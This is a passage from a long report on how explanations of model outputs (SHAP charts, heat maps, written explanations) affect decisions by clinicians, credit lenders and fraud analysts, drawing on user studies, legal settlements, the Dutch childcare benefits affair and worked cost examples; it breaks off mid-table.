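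The largest recent study also used images. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from twelve photographs each. Each physician saw the model's prediction and confidence, either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, similar images, or a short text written by a large language model. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026).

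Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by about 26 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by about 18. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best when the AI gave a prediction without an explanation. The averages support this, but the 8-point gap was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the written explanation did harm.

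The physicians' confidence rose significantly only with heat maps and written explanations, but neither made them more accurate than the plain prediction did. The fraud experiments showed much the same pattern. But physicians who read the written explanations were better at judging when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

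Xu and colleagues also report that wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians, whatever the explanation, and they attribute this to medical expertise. Zewe quotes Xu as saying that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, so a bad explanation "gets caught". This is hard to reconcile with the 11-point loss that Jabbour and colleagues measured. A simpler reason may be that the physicians had very little accuracy to lose, since they were right 11.5% of the time. The better evidence for expertise is that 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did on the same task.

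### From pictures to risk factors

A heat map is harder to interpret than a list of risk factors. A red patch over the lower left lung shows a doctor which area affected the model's output, but not whether the model responded to fluid, a rib, the edge of a pacemaker or something else there. A bar labelled "respiratory rate 28" names the feature and shows whether it raised or lowered the output, and a nurse can check the rate by counting breaths. Heat maps may have failed in these experiments partly because clinicians couldn't interpret them, and bar charts might work better.

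The biased-model result is harder to dismiss. An explanation helps only if the clinician notices that the model relied on something it shouldn't have, and then gives its prediction less weight. Attribution bars could make the bias easier to notice in some cases and harder in others. Low bone density looks out of place on a heat map for pneumonia. In a list of risk factors, the same bias might appear as "age 84", which looks sensible because older patients do get more pneumonia, even if the model gives age far too much weight.

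The anaesthetists and the lung cancer physicians did not work with deliberately biased models, so we can't tell from their results whether attribution bars expose a model's faults. The closest evidence from tabular data is that the fraud analysts lost no more money with irrelevant features than with real explanations. The image studies suggest that adding an explanation to a sound prediction has a small effect, but they don't measure that effect.

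### Thirty-one evaluations without a bad review

Clinicians' opinions of explanations are much more favourable than the accuracy results. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical decision support, published in leading journals and conferences. More than 80% used post-hoc methods such as SHAP. The review classes clinicians' perceptions as positive in 20 evaluations, neutral in 11 and negative in none.

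Samples typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. If 16 of 20 clinicians approve of a tool, the approval rate among all clinicians could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* (2025), only ten clinicians compared explanations from a model that predicts whether Covid patients need to be in hospital, and the detailed findings came from the two who agreed to think aloud while using it. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

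The lack of negative results is probably due in part to what researchers asked, and not to sample size, since small samples produce unfavourable results by chance as well as favourable ones. Most studies relied on surveys, interviews or sessions in which clinicians talked through what they were doing, often with a tool that the researchers had built themselves. A doctor who has just been shown a chart and asked whether it helps has little reason to say no. Journals may also be less likely to publish studies of tools that clinicians disliked.

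In the reviewed studies that measured more than opinion, clinicians' opinions sometimes did not match the other measurements. Matthiesen and colleagues gave cardiology staff LIME explanations of a patient's risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, which made the clinicians more confident but did not change their decisions. Gombolay and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation in neurology and found that clinicians who rated the system as more explainable tended to perform worse.

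Ellenrieder and colleagues, by contrast, found a benefit from heat maps when they studied what radiologists learn from working with a model. Radiologists learned false lessons from a poor model, and heat maps reduced this effect. A test of single diagnoses would miss this benefit, although the study again concerns images.

Gambetti and colleagues conclude that explanations generally improve trust and diagnostic confidence but often increase mental effort and don't match how clinicians reason. The gain in confidence, which they treat as a benefit, is one only if the clinicians have become more accurate or were underconfident to begin with.

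### Conflicting explanations in intensive care

Different attribution methods can give different reasons for the same score. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked how much this bothers the people who receive alerts. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units for 45 to 60 minutes each. The participants looked at two patient cases from a tool that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient's condition will trigger the hospital's early warning system.

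For both patients, two explanation methods each listed three main factors. For one patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, and the other method did not list it. For the other patient, both methods listed the vital sign behind the alarm but ranked it differently.

The disagreement did not bother the participants much as long as the alert was accurate. Six of the 14 said in some form that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because finding out what is wrong with the patient is the staff's job. Twelve treated an explanation as a prompt to review the patient and weighed it with everything else they knew. Three pointed out that different evidence often leads doctors to the same decision.

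This is a reasonable way to treat an alert. If clinicians respond to any of the listed factors by going to the bedside and examining the patient, a wrong factor does little harm. It would do more harm if a nurse told a doctor by phone that the wrong factor was the problem, or if clinicians used it to choose which test to do first.

However, the researchers chose only patients for whom the alert was correct. On a ward, staff can check the condition "provided the alert is accurate" only afterwards, so the interviews can't show how clinicians would react to conflicting reasons for an alert that might be false. The conflict might be a useful warning, or clinicians might pick whichever reason fitted what they already thought.

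The participants had clear views about what an alert should contain:

| What they wanted | Participants who raised it |
|---|---|
| Trends in vital signs and other useful data, in time to act | 10 |
| The patient's history and other illnesses | 9 |
| Short, simple explanations that staff can choose to open | 7 |
| How certain the prediction is, and where it may be biased | 6 |
| Clear graphics with little text | 5 |
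| Likely causes of the deterioration, such as sepsis | 3 |
| Colour coding for severity | 3 |

A standard SHAP chart supplies very little of this. It shows how much a respiratory rate of 28 contributed, but not that the rate was 16 six hours ago, unless the developer has made the change a feature of the model. It includes no measure of certainty, and it can give a long bar to a feature that staff can't use. One senior nurse said that listing a long hospital stay added nothing because it was already a well-understood risk, but that listing physiological measurements did add something.

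Participants expected explanations to matter most to junior staff and less as people gained experience with a tool. Rahman and colleagues make this one of their main conclusions. It is plausible, but it is a forecast, because none of the 14 participants had used an AI-driven decision-support tool. Eleven had used other decision-support tools, and three had used no computer-based tool at all. If the forecast is right, explanations matter most to the staff who are least able to spot a bad one. In the dermatology study, medical students were more easily led by the AI than physicians were.

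### Why clinicians may favour explanations that don't improve their accuracy

Clinicians tend to judge an explanation by whether it matches their own reasoning. Twelve of the 14 Australian participants said that such a match increased their trust. Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) liked SHAP for the same reason. One clinician was pleased to see NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, at the top of the list because that "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was.

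An explanation that matches a doctor's first guess gives her no reason to change her mind. It can make her more confident and more satisfied with the system without changing any of her decisions. If the explanation conflicts with her guess, she might learn something, but she can't tell from the explanation whether the model is wrong, the attribution is unfaithful or she has missed something about the patient.

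Developers and clinicians seem to want different things from explanations. Gambetti and colleagues describe a study by Bienefeld and colleagues, which involved 112 clinicians and developers and focused on a tool for patients with bleeding in the brain. The developers cared about how the model worked, while the clinicians wanted explanations that made clinical sense. SHAP describes how the model works, and clinicians may like it most when its explanations happen to make clinical sense.

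Clinicians may also misread the chart. Participants in the cardiovascular interviews asked for normal ranges on it, which suggests that they wanted to compare the patient with a healthy person, but SHAP compares the patient with the background distribution. Suppose an intensive care model adds 4 points to the risk score for each unit of lactate, and the background average is 3. A patient with a lactate of 2.5 gets a bar of −2, which appears as a factor lowering the risk, although a laboratory would usually report 2.5 as raised. The bar is correct because the patient's lactate is below the background average. A doctor could find the chart clear and intuitive and still wrongly conclude from it that the lactate was normal.

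Clinicians' other reasons for liking explanations are good ones. In a study by Abraham and colleagues, also in the review, anaesthetists, surgeons and critical care doctors valued a tool that listed a patient's risks partly because it made reports quicker to prepare. Seven of the Australian participants thought explanations could relieve mental overload and prompt safety checks. Measures of diagnostic accuracy don't capture these benefits, but a hospital could sensibly pay for an explanation that saves ten minutes at handover, even if it changes no diagnosis.

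One junior doctor in the Australian study said these tools can become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white more than a colleague's intuition. An attribution could therefore settle a disagreement between doctors even if it adds nothing to an individual doctor's judgement.

### When acceptance matters

Defenders of explanations can reply that acceptance itself matters, because a correct alert doesn't help a patient if the nurse dismisses it. Rezaeian and colleagues write that the success of even a good decision-support system depends on clinicians' willingness to use its recommendations. Sivaraman and colleagues watched 24 intensive care clinicians use a system that recommended sepsis treatments and explained them with SHAP. They identified four patterns of behaviour, one of which was ignoring the advice.

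The anaesthesia results support this reply. The model ranked risks better than the anaesthetists, even when they had its help, so they would have been more accurate if they had relied on its estimates more. If a clinical explanation had persuaded them to do so, as it persuaded the clinicians ordering blood, their predictions would have improved even though they had learned nothing about their patients from it.

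The value of higher acceptance depends on how often the model's alerts are correct. Suppose a ward receives 100 alerts, 40 of them correct, and staff act on half of the correct alerts and half of the incorrect ones. If an explanation raises both rates to 70%, staff reach 8 more patients who really are deteriorating and make 12 more unnecessary visits. Most wards would probably accept that. If only 10 of the 100 alerts are correct, staff reach 2 more such patients and make 18 more unnecessary visits. Acceptance rises by the same amount in both cases, so a study that measured only acceptance would show the same success in both wards.

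An explanation is more valuable if it raises acceptance of correct advice but not of wrong advice. Hardly any of the clinical studies report the two separately. Xu and colleagues did, most clearly in a second experiment, in which 623 members of the public judged whether moles were cancerous. Adding a written explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, its prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 points, and the prediction with an explanation raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, the prediction alone lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points, and the prediction with an explanation lowered it by 21.1.

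Taken at face value, those averages mean that the explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so it helped on balance if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The AI was right 83% of the time in the experiment, so the explanation added about 3 points overall. Clinicians would have a different break-even point, perhaps a lower one if they are better at rejecting bad advice. But a model's accuracy can be well above that point on average and well below it for one group of patients, such as the over-80s in the biased-model experiment. A more persuasive explanation would do those patients more harm.

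## Documented cases and the cost of errors

Public cases in which the model was sound and a wrong attribution alone caused the harm are very hard to find. The best-known failures involve a bad model, missing reasons, reasons that staff made up, or officials who treated people harshly regardless of what the software calculated.

The lack of documented cases may mean that wrong attributions do little damage, or that nobody has looked. To prove a case, an investigator would need the model as it was at the time of the decision, the person's data, the background distribution and the attribution that the reader saw. The investigator would then have to recompute the attribution and show that a correct one would have changed what somebody did.

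### A wrong reason in a denial letter

A wrong reason in a denial letter harms the applicant first. US lawmakers wanted refused applicants to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", in a passage that Consumer Compliance Outlook quotes. Suppose an applicant's file wrongly includes somebody else's missed payments, but a faulty attribution leaves them out of the letter, which lists card utilisation instead. She uses $3,000 of savings to pay down her cards, applies again and is refused again.

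Meanwhile, the missed payments stay on her file, and other lenders charge her more because of them. On a five-year car loan of $20,000, paying 14% interest instead of 8% would cost her about $3,600. Once she finds the entry, she can dispute it, and the credit bureau must generally investigate within thirty days. That corrects the file, but she has little chance of recovering the interest from a lender that relied on the file in good faith.

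The lender that sent the letter is liable for her actual damages under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (section 1691e of the U.S. Code). She would have to prove what she lost because of the wrong reason, and the lender could argue that it would have refused her anyway. Regulation B, which the CFPB publishes, also allows punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case against a private lender, and a court can order the lender to pay a successful applicant's legal costs.

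Punitive damages in a class action are limited to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. The limit is therefore $500,000 for any lender worth more than $50 million. For a lender worth $20 million, it is $200,000, or $5 per applicant if 40,000 applicants received faulty letters.

Regulation B also excuses a faulty notice caused by an inadvertent error, meaning a mechanical, electronic or clerical mistake that happened despite procedures reasonably designed to avoid it. A lender that regularly checks its attributions by rerunning the model could try this defence after a software fault, but one that had never checked them would find it much harder to use.

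Regulators can demand far more than private claimants. Asurity's *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices* (2023), an article from a compliance company, describes a consent order of 8 November 2023 in which the CFPB alleged that a major bank had given applicants inaccurate reasons. The bank, Citibank, agreed to pay $25.9 million. According to the CFPB, employees singled out credit card applicants with surnames common among Armenian Americans, refused some of them on that basis, and invented false reasons to give them, so the fault was entirely in the human response.

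### What Massachusetts alleged against Earnest

The closest US case to a faulty attribution appears to be Massachusetts's settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, announced on 10 July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars. The state's allegations are in the settlement agreement, the Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denies them, and no court has ruled on them.

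The office alleged that Earnest sent applicants incorrect or unspecific reasons, and described how this happened:

- Employees who declined an application by hand chose between one and three reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational factors that the models used, such as school rank, degree type and the loan default rate at the applicant's school.
- When the real reason was not on the menu, employees picked another one that was.
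- Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. When it failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had declined the applicant, "without insight" into its decision.

The allegations were that a menu had missing entries, that an explanation sometimes did not exist, and that employees filled the gap with a guess. Nobody alleged that software had ranked the features wrongly, and a perfect attribution would not have added the missing menu entries.

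Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, but it is unclear how much of that relates to the letters. The same sum also settled allegations that the default-rate feature disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, that Earnest automatically refused people without a green card, and that it failed to test its models for unfair effects. The Attorney General's office said in the press release *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that the inaccurate notices had kept applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness, but it did not estimate what this had cost them.

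The settlement's other terms may matter more than the money. Earnest must have methods for confirming that its system of reasons is accurate, and someone must be able to validate each reason on every notice. Federal model-risk guidance has no requirements this specific. Earnest must also use "interpretable models". The agreement does not define that term, so it is unclear whether boosted trees explained with SHAP would qualify.

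Earnest also has to keep an inventory of each underwriting model's parameters and training data, and a record of each applicant's inputs and predictions. With these records, an investigator could recompute an old attribution and compare it with the letter, which would make it possible to prove the kind of case that is missing.

### A wrong reason in fraud review

A fraud analyst who trusts a misleading attribution can release a fraudulent payment or block an honest customer. In the example of the £1,900 payment from a new phone to a new payee, a faulty attribution could give the longest bar to the customer's ten years with the bank. The analyst might then be reassured and release the payment.

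The banks would then bear most of the loss. If a thief made the payment, the customer's bank must normally refund her. If a fraudster tricked her into making it herself, UK rules in force since October 2024 generally require the sending and receiving banks to split a refund of up to £85,000 equally, and let the sending bank deduct up to £100. The banks often can't recover the money because fraudsters move it on quickly.

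If the attribution exaggerated the importance of the new phone, the analyst might block a payment the customer meant to make. A phone call can usually fix this the next morning, but by then she may have missed the deadline for a deposit on a flat. Closing her account is more serious. If the bank also reports her to Cifas, which runs a fraud database that many UK firms share, the entry can stay for up to six years, and other banks may refuse her an account until she gets it removed.

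An analyst who blocks a payment will probably copy the reasons on the screen, such as "new phone, new payee", into the case notes, so the notes can't be used to check whether the attribution was right. Banks also keep fraud files confidential, which may be why the best public record of reviewers who were given no reasons comes from a government benefits office.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

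The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and recalculates the amount afterwards, so parents may have to repay some of it. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority used a risk classification model to choose which new applications and changes its staff would review. According to a 2021 letter from the finance ministry to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*), the model scored each one between 0 and 1, based on past examples of correct and incorrect applications. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% were below 0.2. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, staff in principle reviewed every application above 0.8 and the highest-scoring ones below that.

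The ministry wrote that these reviewers did not know why an application had come to them or what its risk score was. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens likewise found that they could not see which indicators had produced the score.

The tax authority could probably have supplied reasons easily. Training the model produced a scorecard with a value for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare provider. For each application, it could have printed the largest values without using SHAP.

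One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and lacking it raised the score. Its influence shrank over the years as the model received more examples of correct applications from non-citizens, and the office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that using it was unlawful and discriminatory. The trade magazine Computable reports that the tax authority was fined €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data.

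A reviewer who had seen "not a Dutch citizen" among the reasons might have challenged the model years earlier. But seeing that reason could also have confirmed a reviewer's prejudice. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that civil servants referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". Hiding scores from reviewers is also defensible, because a person who hasn't seen a score can't defer to it.

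Knowing the reasons for the score would not have helped anyone find what was wrong with an application either. The ministry found that the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare cases included a disproportionate number of people with family incomes under €20,000, no partner, several children in childcare or a long journey to the childcare provider. None of these characteristics is a mistake on a form. An attribution would have shown why an application resembled past ones with mistakes, but the reviewer and the parent needed to know whether this application contained any.

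Most of the harm came after the model selected someone for review. Reviewers asked for documents, and if a parent did not send them, or the office failed to record them properly, staff wrongly adjusted the benefit. A missing signature could be enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid, which easily came to tens of thousands of euros, according to Amnesty International. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

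The accounts differ on how selection alone affected payments. Amnesty International says payments were suspended immediately. The ministry wrote that new applicants waited up to a few months for their first payment, while people already receiving the benefit kept it and waited only for any increase they had requested. The ministry's account is more detailed, but the ministry had an interest in making the model seem less harmful. Even by that account, a low-income parent with a new job could have gone a few months without help with childcare bills.

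As at the Singapore bank OCBC, the model could also learn to repeat the reviewers' mistakes, because the office used the applications they had handled as new training examples. The office also added some randomly chosen applications, which would have reduced this effect but not removed it.

The harm therefore had several causes, including a discriminatory indicator, the failure to give reviewers and parents reasons, and the treatment of people who had made small errors, both by officials and under the law. Amnesty International does not argue that the model caused all the harm, and the ministry also blames the severity of the benefits rules. Giving reviewers the reasons for the model's output might have exposed the citizenship indicator, but parents would still have faced the same repayment rules.

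Attributions helped outsiders examine a Danish welfare-fraud model called "Really Single". GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists, published SHAP values for the model, and several inputs about housing and residency appeared to strongly influence its predictions. The values described the model as a whole, not any one person's case, but people could use them to debate whether housing should count as evidence of fraud.

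### Repairing the harm in the Netherlands

The affair brought down the Dutch government in January 2021, and the repair work continues. In October 2026, NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported that the budget for it was approaching €12 billion. About 70,000 people had come forward as possible victims, and the government had recognised 44,000 of them. The budget works out at roughly €270,000 per recognised parent. This is not the average payment, because the money also covers children and administration.

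Sandra Palmen, the minister responsible, hopes to finish by the end of 2027. That looks difficult. The foundation that handles many of the claims for extra compensation was settling about 300 a month and needed to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

The compensation scheme has probably produced errors too. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. NRC relied on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos. If NRC's figure is right, it equals nearly half the number of parents the government has recognised as victims. Individual checks would have excluded more of these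 people, but would also have kept real victims waiting longer.

Compensation can't reverse an eviction or a divorce, and the parents who applied weren't the only people harmed. In a judgment published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children (cited in Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of parliamentary questions). Dutch courts are still deciding who counts as a victim more than eight years after the office stopped adding citizenship to childcare scores.

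### Asthma and pneumonia

In the best-known medical case, an explanation was correct and may have prevented harm. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

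Another model, which learned readable rules from the same data, had a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send these patients home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

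The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients, so it harmed no one. It had probably learned the same pattern about asthma, but they were more worried about other patterns that no one could see.

The fault was in how the researchers planned to use the model. It could correctly predict deaths under the hospitals' usual care, but the decision to send someone home depends on what would happen without that care. The rule described the pattern accurately, and people responded to it correctly. A doctor who dismissed "asthma lowers risk" as a software error and relied on the score anyway would have gained nothing from a correct explanation.

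Caruana and colleagues later used data from 14,199 pneumonia patients to train a model in which the effect of each feature, and of a limited number of feature pairs, can be plotted on its own graph. This model also treated asthma as lowering risk, but a doctor could see this on the graph and correct it. The model was about as accurate as the more complex models the researchers tested.

A SHAP chart for one patient might not have given the same warning. Asthma could appear as a short bar below age, blood pressure and breathing rate, or be left out if the chart lists only the top few features. The problem is easier to spot by reviewing asthma's effect across all patients before anyone uses the model. Deleting asthma from the inputs might not fix the problem, because the model could learn a similar pattern from related data, such as wheezing.

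### Two sepsis models

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

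Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospital stays. At the threshold tested, Epic's model would have raised an alert for 6,971 stays, of which only 843, or 12%, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two thirds of the total. Clinicians had failed to give antibiotics in time in only 183 of the sepsis cases it flagged. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Epic disputed the findings and later released a revised version of the model.

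This was a failure of the model, and better attributions could have helped very little. A patient whose score never reaches the threshold triggers no alert, so nobody reads an explanation. For the 88% of alerts that were false, an accurate list of what drove the score might help a nurse dismiss the alert faster, but a convincing list could also send her to the bedside unnecessarily.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina and colleagues, 2024) reports better results for a model at the University of California San Diego. The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis, treated before or after two emergency departments began using the model. Its alerts went to a nurse and listed the main features behind the score. Deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%, and the share of patients who received the recommended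 set of early treatments rose by 5 points.

The improvement may be due to the alert, the list of features, staff training or other changes in the same period. The earlier months, for example, included part of the Covid pandemic. The system as a whole seems to save lives, but the result does not show that the attributions contributed, because no group of nurses received the alert without the list.

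A wrong attribution on a hospital ward could cause irreversible harm. Suppose a man recovering from bowel surgery is leaking fluid from the join in his bowel, and an unfaithful attribution ranks his oxygen level first and his lactate far down the list of factors behind his risk score. The team orders a chest X-ray, treats a suspected lung infection, and scans his abdomen six hours later than it would have with a faithful attribution. If he dies, a review would probably record a late diagnosis. Because the score was right and the alert was on time, the reviewers would have no particular reason to check whether the ranking matched the model.

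### What explanations could cost per thousand alerts

Since the public cases don't reveal how much a misleading explanation costs, a calculation with invented numbers can at least show what the answer depends on. Suppose a fraud team reviews 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are fraud and 800 are honest payments. The team adds explanations to its screen, with these effects:

| Effect of the explanations | Change | Value |
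|---|---|---|
| Missed fraud rises from 10% to 12% | 4 more cases at $400 | −$1,600 |
| False blocks fall from 15% to 14% | 8 fewer cases at $40 | +$320 |
| Each review is 10 seconds shorter | 2.8 hours at $40 an hour | +$111 |
| Net result | | −$1,169 |

The team loses about $1,170 per 1,000 alerts, although most of its usual indicators have improved. Reviews are faster, fewer customers complain about blocked payments, and accuracy rises from 86.0% to 86.4% (136 mistakes per 1,000 alerts instead of 140). A manager who monitored only speed and accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped.

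The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the value at which the loss would disappear.

| Assumption | Value used | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fraud with explanations | 12% | 10.5% |
| Cost of a missed fraud | $400 | $108 |
| Cost of a false block | $40 | $186 |
| False blocks with explanations | 14% | 10.3% |
| Time saved per review | 10 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 20% | 6% |

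SHAP is least likely to break even by saving analysts time. In the second retailer experiment, SHAP made analysts slower. With the score alone, they spent about 38 seconds of their own time on a review, so they could not have saved the 115 seconds needed to break even.

Whether the explanations save money depends partly on the share of alerts that are fraud. If only 5% of the alerts were fraud, the same changes in error rates would mean one more missed fraud and between nine and ten fewer false blocks, and the team would gain about $90. A bank that lowers its alert threshold usually reduces this share, so the same explanations could lose money at one threshold and make money at another.

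The $40 cost of a false block covers only the bank's staff time and lost business. If we value the customer's wasted afternoon and missed deadline at another $150, the total is $190, just over the break-even value. Explanations would then be worthwhile for the bank and its customers together, but they would still lose the bank money.

The result depends most on missed fraud. If analysts missed one more fraud per 1,000 alerts with explanations than without, the team would still be slightly better off using them, but two more would leave it worse off. The experiments with fraud analysts are far too small to detect a difference that size, since the largest had about 75 frauds in each condition. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of frauds missed from 10% to 12%, a bank would need about 3,800 frauds with explanations and another 3,800 without. At 200 frauds per 1,000 alerts,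 that means 38,000 alerts, or 76 days' work for a team that handles 500 a day.

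## How to act on an attribution in each job

Most published advice on acting on attributions comes from researchers and bank staff who devised a procedure and demonstrated it on example data. Few tested whether their procedure leads to better letters, fraud decisions or care. The main exception is advice about the order in which people see a case and the model's recommendation. Several experiments have varied that order, with mixed results.

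### From attributions to a denial letter

A credit analyst, or the software that does the routine work, should start by grouping inputs that measure the same thing. Nair and colleagues merged ten inputs into five groups for a neural network trained on simulated credit card data. For one declined applicant, with a predicted default risk of 86%, the main shares of the log-odds gap to the reference point were:

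| Separate inputs | Share | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts over 30 days late | 31.3% | Late accounts and amounts | 75.7% |
| Amount past due | 28.9% | Credit age | 30.2% |
| Credit age | 26.5% | | |
| Accounts over 60 days late | 16.6% | | |

Without grouping, late payments would take up three of the four reasons a letter has room for. The shares exceed 100% because the applicant's balances had attributions in the opposite direction. The separate shares of the three late-payment inputs sum to 76.8%, not the group's 75.7%, so the software should calculate the group's attribution directly. These results come from one simulated dataset, but FinRegLab's tests on real credit records also found that grouping increased agreement between tools.

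The next step is to choose the background and record it. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and compared each declined applicant with a background of 50 applicants who had only just passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the declined applicant. Switching between these two backgrounds gave 32% of declined applicants a different leading reason. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula did so for only about 7%, so errors in the model mattered much less.

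In the most extreme case, an applicant had one seriously late account and was using 53% of her card limits. Compared with the random group, late payments contributed 1.87 to her log-odds gap and card debt contributed −0.07. Compared with the similar group, whose members had all paid late too, late payments contributed 0.61 and card debt contributed 1.14.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the letter has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her. Nair and colleagues' example used a reference with a predicted risk of 1.6%, although their lender would have accepted anyone up to 25%. The argument is sound but doesn't settle which reference to use, because both of Sudjianto and Burakov's groups were already close to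 the threshold. Neither paper tested which comparison helps applicants more. A lender should at least set one rule for choosing the comparison in advance, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the most convenient reason, and should store the reference records and model version with each decision.

A group is usually too broad to serve as a reason code. An attribution to "card debt" doesn't show whether the problem is a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit, so the analyst has to look at the values. The applicant in the extreme case had a limit close to the similar group's average ($30,809 against $29,493) but owed about twice as much. The analyst could therefore fairly cite "heavy use of available credit" but not "credit limit too low". If no code fits, the analyst should write the reason out in words. Massachusetts accused Earnest's employees of choosing the nearest code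 from a menu instead.

The analyst should then compare the named items with the credit report and the application. This check can miss the entry that matters most. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation add 4 to the log-odds of default when they occur together, but neither adds anything on its own.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor changed |
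|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A letter with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the utilisation figure is wrong, the applicant would not know to check it, although correcting it would help her more than changing either listed item. The analyst should therefore also verify the items at the top of the right-hand column. That column can mislead too, because when either of two problems is enough for a penalty, changing only one of them does not remove it. Checking the top of both lists takes a few extra runs of the model. Shanklin and colleagues base their case for this on an invented example, and they did not measure how many wrong entries such a check would catch.

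Finally, the analyst can test whether the stated reasons could change the decision by replacing them with the reference values and rerunning the model. For the applicant with the 86% risk, removing the contribution of late payments would lower the risk to about 6%, well below the lender's 25% limit. Removing only that of credit age would leave it at about 50%. Both figures assume that the groups' effects add up, which is roughly true here because the main interactions were within groups. A true reason may not change the decision on its own, but the lender must still report it. If the model still refuses the applicant after the analyst has replaced every stated reason, the letter omits something important. Researchers have used tests like this to compare attribution methods on lending data, but not to find out whether lenders that adopt them send more accurate letters.

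### Deciding before seeing the explanation

A fraud analyst can look at a payment and form a view before opening the model's explanation, to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

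*To Trust or to Think* (Gajos, 2021) tested designs that make users think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. In the experiment, which had 199 participants, people followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a bank that chose its screens based on what analysts liked might reject the most effective one.

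*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence from professionals. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output along with the image, and eight had to record their own answers before seeing it. The last two rows of the table cover only the findings on which experts usually agree.

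| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
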